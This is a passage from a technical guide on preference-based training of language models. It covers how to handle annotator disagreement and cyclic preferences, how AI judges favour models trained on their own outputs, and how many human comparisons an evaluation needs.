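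Cho and colleagues' own method allows for ties, where the two responses are about equally good, as well as correct and reversed labels. It chooses among the three by how strongly the current policy's scores support the label, relative to other pairs. For a likely tie, it pulls the two responses' scores together. Its win rate against plain DPO averaged 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When both answers are acceptable, a tie is a better description than an error. But the method still relies on the policy's scores to decide which labels to reverse, so it may still reverse labels that reflect unpopular preferences.

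More labels from the same people may not solve this. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models of individual annotators are more accurate for people who agree more with others, and that the number of labels per person had no significant effect. A developer who uses reliability weights should keep every reliability at 0.5 or above, so that a low reliability can reduce a vote's weight to zero but can't turn it into a vote for the other option. The developer can also check how often the annotators with the lowest reliability agree with each other. People who click at random on two-way choices will agree about half the time, so a higher rate suggests a shared minority taste.

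### Using strength of preference

Votes of 3–1 and 4–0 both favour response A, but the 4–0 vote suggests a larger difference in quality. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to reflect such differences. It ranks several comparisons by strength of preference, and the model learns to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger.

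Suppose the leads in three comparisons are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, sorted from strongest to weakest. The model should make this order likely:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, always ranked last. Without it, the formula would reward putting the comparisons in the right order even if the model preferred the wrong response in every one. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

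Only the order of the signals matters, so they don't need a common scale. For example, if the signal is response time, the method can rank each person's comparisons separately, so naturally slow readers cause no distortion.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, repeating each experiment 30 times. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over a Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators had to answer several other questions per pair.

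Annotator agreement was the most useful signal, but vote shares contain the same information. The experiment had no Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, so it doesn't show that ranking the comparisons is better than using soft targets. Part of the improvement on MultiPref's test pairs may have come from a steadier loss, since even a model trained on randomly ordered comparisons beat the standard model there, though not on RewardBench 2.

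Agreement among people isn't the same as strength of feeling, as the earlier examples on average utility showed. The method also discards ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language model policy with the resulting reward models.

### Keeping only the items on which evaluators agree

The most drastic way to handle disagreement is to discard the disputed examples. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with DMAPO, a method described in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. Mistral-7B wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, 54,236 in total. Three copies of the language model Qwen3-8B then scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points. A response was kept as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, and as a bad example if all three were at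 most 4. In both cases, the scores also had to be close together.

Only 1,871 responses (3.45%) passed the filter. Yao and colleagues trained Mistral on them with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The trained model scored 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Mistral scored 7.41 before training, 7.25 after training on 20,000 unfiltered examples, and 7.10 after training on 1,871 responses drawn at random. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the model trained on filtered responses to those of a strong competing method in 50.4% of comparisons and preferred the competitor's in 27.1%, with the rest tied.

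Selection therefore helped Mistral, but disagreement was probably not the main reason the filter rejected responses. The three evaluators gave identical scores on more than half the responses, and the average score was about 5.5. Most rejected responses were middling, so the filter may work largely because clearly good and clearly bad examples are easier to learn from.

The three evaluators also measured different qualities, so a disagreement between them often reflects a trade-off. For example, DMAPO would discard a thorough answer that scored 9 for helpfulness and 4 for conciseness. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, so the filter removes many of the responses that would show how people weigh detail against brevity. The trained model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations. With Llama-3.1-8B,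 the score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. DMAPO took 13.8 hours of GPU time, most of it spent finding the examples, whereas ordinary DPO took 2.0 hours.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns against demanding high agreement in human labels. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs of responses on which four annotators are unanimous. This filter keeps 41% of the pairs that divide people 80–20, but only 16% of those that divide them 60–40. In about one in six of the 60–40 pairs it keeps, all four annotators happened to choose the response that most people like less. The policy then trains on every remaining pair as if nobody disagreed. In Ali and colleagues' data, requiring full agreement would have removed about 85% of the rated responses.

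Soft targets would keep these items without overstating how much people agree.

### Training against a set of plausible matrices

Soft targets treat a vote share as if it were the true preference, and ordinary Nash training does the same with the whole matrix. Robust Nash Alignment, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, instead looks for a policy that does well under every matrix reasonably close to the estimate. The distance between a possible matrix $p$ and the estimate $p^*$ is a sum over all pairs of responses:

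$$D(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^*_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^*_{ij}}\right]$$

A matrix is plausible if this sum is no more than a budget $\rho$. The method then chooses the policy that does best against the least favourable combination of opponent and plausible matrix. The whole budget can go into changing a single pair, which makes narrow majorities the easiest to overturn:

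| Estimated preference | Cost of changing it to 0.5 | Lowest value with a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.0008 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The budget should depend on the number of votes. As a rough guide, the usual 95% range for one pair corresponds to a budget of 1.9 divided by the number of votes, or 0.38 for five votes and 0.019 for a hundred. Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of budget to the developer.

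Finding the least favourable opponent and matrix together is hard to do exactly, so the algorithm solves an easier version with four players:

- the policy that the developer wants to train;
- an opponent that tries to beat it;
- the preference matrix, which changes to help the opponent;
- a price on moving the matrix away from the estimate, which rises when the matrix exceeds the budget.

The payoff is that of the usual preference game with its KL penalty, plus a Lagrange multiplier times the amount by which the matrix exceeds the budget. The policy and the multiplier are updated to raise this payoff, and the opponent and the matrix to lower it. Each step updates all four, using each one's latest gradient plus its change from the previous gradient. Adding this change accounts in advance for the others' updates and keeps the four from cycling. The final policy is the average of the policies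 from all steps.

If the true matrix is in the set, the policy's worst-case payoff is a lower bound on its real one. That bound can't exceed one half, because an opponent can always copy the policy. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, for a fixed list of responses, the algorithm gets close to the best possible worst-case payoff as the number of steps grows, apart from a remaining error. Unless a further condition holds, their upper limit on this error is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$, where $\rho$ is the budget and $\tau$ is the size of the KL penalty. One of their experiments uses a budget of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.05, so $\rho/(4\tau)$ is 1, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. They state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee.

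The experiments are more encouraging. The first used 60 invented prompts with three responses each. Preferences among the responses formed a cycle, with one very narrow majority and two wide ones. When the test allowed the same budget as training, robust training gave a better worst-case payoff than ordinary Nash training on all 60 prompts. The gains averaged 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse than ordinary Nash training when the preferences moved by only 0.05 or 0.1, so overestimating the uncertainty can hurt performance.

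The second experiment used 8,000 film-review openings from IMDb, each with eight possible continuations. Its three "annotator groups" were scoring rules that favoured detailed, short or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the three, then changed the mixture and checked which policy the new population would prefer. The robust policy won under at least 76.6% of the new mixtures in every setting, and the smallest training budget worked best. The 76.6% figure doesn't show how large the wins were, because a policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every mixture would score 100%.

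A small Qwen model learned to summarize Reddit posts from the preferences of PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly. Three AI judges not used in training then compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The robust policy beat ordinary Nash training in five of six combinations of judge and budget, with win rates from 57.7% to 73.2%. In the sixth, its win rate was 49.2%, effectively a tie. The robust version also trained a separate opponent, while the ordinary one used a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, so some of the gain may come from facing a better opponent.

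All three tests either changed the preferences artificially or changed the judge. The method addresses a problem with small human samples, but a useful next test would estimate the matrix from a few human votes per pair and score the policy with many new human votes.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, with the latest policy writing the responses that people or judges compare next. Some also replace the reference policy with the latest one, so that the penalty only limits how far each round moves. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study both practices with IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO. If each round fits the preferences exactly, the next policy is

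$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \mu_t)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the reference follows the current policy. At 0, the original reference stays in place, and at 1, the latest policy replaces it completely. The responses for comparison come from $\mu_t$, a mixture with a share $\lambda$ from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. (Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the penalty used here.)

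A policy can collapse even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the original reference produces each half the time, and the penalty is 0.1. One round gives A a probability of 73%. With $\alpha$ at 0, further rounds leave it there. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it rises to 88% and stops, and with $\alpha$ at 0.9, it ends above 99.9%. If the latest policy replaces the reference after every round, each round increases the log-odds of A by the same amount. After five rounds, the policy produces A 99.3% of the time, the same probability that one round would give if everyone preferred A.

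Chen and colleagues prove that this happens more generally when preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. When $\alpha = 1$, all the probability goes to the best response. When $\alpha$ is smaller, the policy becomes more concentrated as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows. Starting from a more varied reference policy doesn't prevent this, because later rounds dilute its influence.

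If preferences form a cycle, the policy may instead keep moving. For three responses in an even cycle, where each majority has margin $a$ and the original reference is uniform, the policy oscillates if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

In the cycle with majorities of two to one, the margin is 1/6. With a penalty of 0.1, a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, the left side is 0.93, so a policy that starts close to the Nash policy converges. If the reference moves halfway to the current policy each round, the left side becomes 1.18 and the policy oscillates. Taking half the responses from a fixed source lowers it to 0.48. Chen and colleagues also give a stricter condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point. With a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, this cycle meets that condition only if the penalty is above 0.144.

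They checked the theory on matrices built from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. For every pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one of the rated qualities at random and turned the difference in human scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 matrices with a cycle and 4,924 with strong transitivity. Over 3,000 rounds of the formula, a larger $\alpha$ or a smaller penalty increased oscillation for the matrices with a cycle and concentration for those with strong transitivity.

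People gave the scores, but the cycles may come from the change of criterion, as in the datasets built from UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues also applied the formula directly to the matrices, without training a language model. A real training run would add sampling error and imperfect fitting. Collapse is probably a more common danger than cycling for human preference data, since it needs only a narrow majority.

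### Diagnosing a failing run

A rising loss or a disappointing win rate can have many causes, so it helps to check the policy's implied preference, $\sigma(m)$, on pairs with several votes, and to sample several responses to the same prompt after each round.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Implied preferences approach 1 on pairs with split votes | Majority labels, or vote shares from too few people | Use soft targets and add an imaginary vote to each side |
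| Implied preferences match the votes, but the win rate hardly rises | Narrow margins | Accept the small gain, or collect more votes before lowering the penalty |
| Some annotators' reliability keeps falling | Careless work or a minority taste | Check whether these people agree with themselves and with each other before reducing their weight |
| The policy improves in general but gets worse at one kind of task | A filter removed the examples that task needed | Compare discarded and kept items, and restore disputed ones with soft targets |
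| Robust training leaves the policy too cautious | The uncertainty budget is too large | Set the budget from the number of votes per pair |
| Responses to each prompt become more alike every round | The reference moves with the policy | Return to the original reference, or raise the penalty |
| Round 2 beats round 1, round 3 beats round 2, and round 1 beats round 3 | Oscillation around a cycle | Fix the reference, include responses from a fixed source, and raise the penalty |

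If the cause remains unclear, the developer can repeat the run with simulated votes on the same pairs. The simulation should have the same number of votes per pair as the human data and similar margins, but use a known preference for each pair. If the method also fails on the simulated votes, it needs more labels or a different penalty. If it fails only on the human votes, the developer can next check those labels for order effects, careless annotators, and groups of annotators with different preferences.

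## Evaluating the trained policy

A win rate from the judge that labelled the training data is weak evidence of whether the policy learned what people want. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, the starting model gives each half the time, and the trained policy always gives the one the judge prefers. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then 75% according to the judge, counting identical responses as half a win. If everyone agrees with the judge on 70% of prompts and no one does on the rest, the win rate according to people is only 60%. If everyone agrees with the judge on just half of the prompts, the judge's win rate is still 75%, but people like the trained policy no better than the starting model.

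### One model as teacher, annotator, opponent and judge

The same model can help produce a policy's training data and then judge the result. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues studied Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a game-based method that originally used GPT-4 for both labels and scores. They rebuilt DNO from its published description and tested it in 2024 on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o first wrote a model answer to every prompt. In each of three rounds, the policy added five responses, GPT-4o rated all six from 0 to 6, and the policy trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings were well apart. GPT-4o then judged the finished policy on AlpacaEval 2 against two opponents, one of which was GPT-4o itself.

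In a second run, Llama 3.1 70B did the rating. The table shows how many points each run added to the win rate of the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as judge both times:

| Annotator | Against GPT-4o, length-corrected | Against GPT-4o, raw | Against an older GPT-4, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4 | 11.9 | 9.3 |

The difference between 13.6 and 8.4 may arise because GPT-4o, as judge, favors answers that match its own annotations, or because it is simply the better annotator. Tsai and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two explanations. The raw gains are also nearly equal, so most of the difference depends on the correction for length, which nobody has validated for answers as long as these. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, changing the annotator made no difference against the older GPT-4. An experiment that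 kept the annotator and changed the judge would settle the matter.

Tsai and colleagues state that they ran no human preference study and did not test how DNO handles intransitive preferences, although handling them is the usual reason for using such a method. They could not have tested this with their training data, because GPT-4o rated the responses on one scale, which rules out cyclic preferences.

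### Preference leakage

The general name for this problem is preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an inflated score that a judge gives a model because the judge is related to the generator of the data that model was trained on. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

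To measure leakage, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge the two copies against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from both judges. The score was 23.6%. If a copy's average win rate were 50%, it would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model.

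| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for models trained to imitate a teacher's answers. When the teacher only labelled pairs for DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. A developer who uses an AI judge only for labels therefore faces less risk than one who also trains on the judge's responses. Tsai and colleagues' DNO runs fall in between, because GPT-4o wrote the preferred response in 23% to 67% of the pairs, depending on the round.

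Leakage also varied a lot between pairs of models, and the score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers. A judge that favours its own student may also be right that the student's answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this in the similar case of judges rating their own answers. It subtracts how often those answers are better and counts only the remainder as bias. Li and colleagues' main score has no such correction.

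Asking a judge whether it recognises its student's work does not guard against leakage. The judges did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### What happens when the judge changes

Using a judge from another company is the obvious remedy, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how much it helps. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges from three companies compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that already had a visitor's vote. The battles covered nine systems in 33 pairings. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted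 as a tie.

The "correct conclusions" below are for the 23 pairings in which human votes showed a clear winner. The last column shows how much more a judge favoured its own company's systems than other companies' systems, relative to human voters:

| Judge | Rank correlation with voters | Correct conclusions, out of those it reached | Own-company preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | +19 points |
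| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | −14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | +17 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | −4 points |

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A rank correlation of 0.89 means two of these pairs are in the wrong order, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means fifteen. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

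The judges also agreed poorly with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, but this is weaker evidence against them than their failures on the rankings. If people split 60–40 on every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would have a kappa of only 0.2. Rankings average over many votes, so disagreement between individuals affects them less.

Requiring two judges from different companies to agree raised accuracy from an average of 80% to 90%, entirely by filtering out Luna's mistakes. It did not improve accuracy for Haiku and Flash-Lite, because their only wrong conclusion was the same one. Any pair that included Luna reached a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairings. Without human labels, a developer cannot tell whether requiring a given pair to agree will filter out mistakes.

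More verdicts from a poor judge did not help either. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled 22 of the 23 pairings with just 25 verdicts, but Luna had not settled 16 of them after as many as 100. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its results. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the data, citing logistical reasons. The study still makes a good case for spending the first few hundred dollars on human labels that show which judge to trust.

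Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles they decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voters in those battles may have had preferences most people don't share, and one vote per battle isn't enough to tell which. If people split 60–40 on every pair and all three judges sided with the majority, all three would contradict the voter 40% of the time.

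### What a hundred votes on every pair reveal

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 100 people from one university each judge the same 400 pairs of answers. Each pair set an AI answer against a real one from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit, and the annotators chose which they would rather like or endorse. The AI answers came from prompting and rewriting, not from preference training, but the same design would work for a trained policy.

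Suppose a policy wins 60% of votes. There are at least three ways this could happen:

| What people prefer | Votes on each prompt | One person's win rate for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the policy on 60% of prompts and its rival on the rest | Unanimous | 60% |
| 60% of people prefer the policy on every prompt, and 40% never do | 60–40 | 100% or 0% |
| Everyone slightly prefers the policy on every prompt | 60–40 | About 60% |

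If each prompt gets only one label, each from a different person, all three cases look the same. The developer can tell them apart if every annotator labels every prompt, because the labels then show how people split on each prompt and how each person votes across prompts. This matters because a policy that loses on certain prompts can be retrained on those prompts, whereas if 40% of people never like a policy, the developer may need to train a different version for them.

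People in this study mostly agreed on the rewritten answers, with an average kappa between two annotators of 0.73, which corresponds to a typical split of about 93 to 7. The annotators came from a single university, so they may have had similar tastes, which would raise agreement. The order of the answers was random "at the item level". If that means all 100 people saw a pair in the same order, any habit of picking the first answer would also have raised agreement.

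The rewritten answers won the majority vote on 67.4% of 132 pairs, with a 95% interval from 59.0% to 74.8%. The interval is wide despite the 13,200 votes because they cover only 132 prompts, which limits what they show about answers to new prompts. If the votes were independent, the interval would extend less than one percentage point either side. Having every annotator vote on every pair is therefore an inefficient way to estimate the average precisely. At 100 votes per pair and \$1.30 per vote, 400 pairs would cost \$52,000.

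A majority win rate also doesn't reflect margins. A policy that people prefer 51–49 on every prompt wins 100% of majority votes and 51% of individual ones. Papers should report the share of individual votes, at least alongside the majority figure.

The wording of the question also mattered, because people can recognise the AI answer and still prefer it. Annotators chose both the answer they preferred and the one that looked more like a real user's. For the rewritten answers, the majority's two choices differed on 44% of pairs.

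### A plan for the evaluation

Before training begins, the developer should set aside some annotators as well as some prompts. Testing on the new prompts shows whether the policy has learned more than its training examples, and having the new annotators judge its responses shows whether it has learned more than the tastes of the people who labelled those examples. If the policy does well on new prompts with its original annotators but not with new ones, adding prompts won't fix the problem, though adding annotators might.

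The main comparison should be with plain DPO, trained from the same starting model on the same labels and responses. Tsai and colleagues report that DNO beat ordinary DPO by 8.3 points, but their DPO model learned from older ratings of other models' answers. They acknowledge that the missing control is DPO trained on the pairs from DNO's first round. Both methods also need the same amount of tuning. Two other methods in that study had little tuning and scored below the untrained model, and Tsai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about them. Each method should have at least three training runs, because collecting more votes on one policy doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

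People should compare the trained and untrained policies directly and have the option of a tie, because the treatment of ties can change how far AI judges appear to differ from people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the untrained one on 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the untrained one on 8.7%. Counting ties as half a win raises the trained policy's score to 75% with AI judges and 71% with people, which narrows the gap from 12.6 percentage points to 4.

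An AI judge can extend the test to more prompts than people could cover. The judge should not have written or labelled any of the training data, and it should come from a different model family. It should also be checked again against the held-out annotators, because the policy's style may have moved away from that of the responses used in the check it passed earlier. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the alternative annotator test to data whose annotators labelled different items, recommends using at least 100 items for this check.

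Results should be broken down by annotator pool and by any groups the policy is meant to serve. Changing the pool alone can move a win rate by two or three points. The lowest group result, called the worst-group win rate, is usually an underestimate because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. If five groups each truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time and each casts 200 votes, the lowest measured win rate will average about 51%. The developer should name the groups in advance and collect new votes from the lowest-scoring group before concluding that the policy fails it.

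A developer who claims that a method reaches a Nash policy should test the trained policy against several opponents, including one trained specifically to beat it, and report the lowest win rate.

### How many comparisons it takes

For $n$ independent votes and a true win rate $p$, the standard error of the measured win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a win rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 1,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, that is 3.1 percentage points on either side. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, it is about 3.5 points.

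Suppose the new policy truly wins 52% of the time, a gain of 2 points over an even split. About 2,400 votes shrink the interval to 2 points either side, but the measured rate will fall below 52% half the time, so the test would miss the gain as often as it found it. For an 80% chance of finding it, the number is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\times 0.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 4{,}900$$

Comparing two policies through a common opponent takes more comparisons than testing them head to head. To detect a 2-point difference between their win rates on separate prompts, each policy needs about 9,800 comparisons. Using the same prompts for both reduces this number, because some prompts are hard for either policy. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired differences gives 4,900 prompts, each used once per policy. The total is then 9,800 comparisons, still twice as many as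 a head-to-head test needs.

All of this assumes independent votes, but one person's votes are correlated. Someone who likes short answers will repeatedly favour the terser policy. If each person judges $k$ different prompts and the correlation between two votes by the same person is $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (k-1)\rho$. This factor, called the design effect, is the same as for the votes of correlated AI judges.

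The table takes $\rho = 0.05$, which means that people's individual win rates for the new policy typically differ from the average by about 11 points:

| Votes per person | Design effect | 95% interval with 1,000 votes | Votes to detect a 2-point gain | Cost at \$1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±3.1 points | 4,900 | \$6,400 |
| 10 | 1.45 | ±3.7 points | 7,100 | \$9,200 |
| 50 | 3.45 | ±5.8 points | 16,900 | \$22,000 |

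Having each annotator judge more prompts can't fully make up for a small panel. If votes from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, twenty annotators provide at most as much information as 20/0.05 = 400 independent votes. Their confidence interval therefore can't be narrower than ±4.9 percentage points, however many prompts they judge.

Several votes on the same prompt are correlated too, usually much more strongly. With a correlation of 0.73, the 13,200 votes on rewritten answers in Zhang, Xiang and colleagues' study provide about as much information as 180 independent votes. The best way to estimate an average win rate on a fixed budget is therefore to recruit many people and collect one vote on each of many prompts. Measuring how people disagree requires a separate, smaller set of prompts with many votes on each.

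When the same people and prompts appear in many comparisons, the simplest way to get a confidence interval that doesn't understate the uncertainty is to resample both. The developer draws a new set of people and a new set of prompts from the data, with replacement, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this a thousand times. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show that ignoring repetition can understate how many ratings are needed. They simulated comparisons between two models using real safety and toxicity ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. A method that ignored this batching found a significant difference in accuracy with 500 ratings, but needed 2,500 once it accounted for the batches.

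### Questions for a paper on diverse or cyclic preferences

A paper may report a real improvement and still give no evidence that its method handles disagreement or cycles. These questions help to tell the two apart:

- **Could the training preferences form a cycle at all?** Ratings on one scale can't, and neither can a reward model that gives each response one score.
- **Did new people reproduce the cycles?** Cycles that come from changing the criterion, or from a handful of votes, may not exist in any population.
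- **Which models wrote, labelled and scored the responses?** Huang and colleagues checked their hybrid model's results with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and all three ranked the methods the same way. Judges from one family may share a bias, so the comparison with human labels on 500 samples is the more useful of their checks.
- **Who are the "diverse annotators"?** They may be people, invented profiles, scoring rules or several reward models. Only people can show that the method suits people.
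- **Did anyone who supplied training labels also score the policy?** If so, the result may not extend to other users.
- **Did plain DPO get the same labels, the same responses and as much tuning?** Without that, the gain may come from better data.
- **How did the worst-served group fare?** An average can rise while one group loses, and groups chosen after seeing the results prove little.
- **What does the interval cover?** It should allow for repeated people and prompts, and the paper should say how many times the authors trained each policy.
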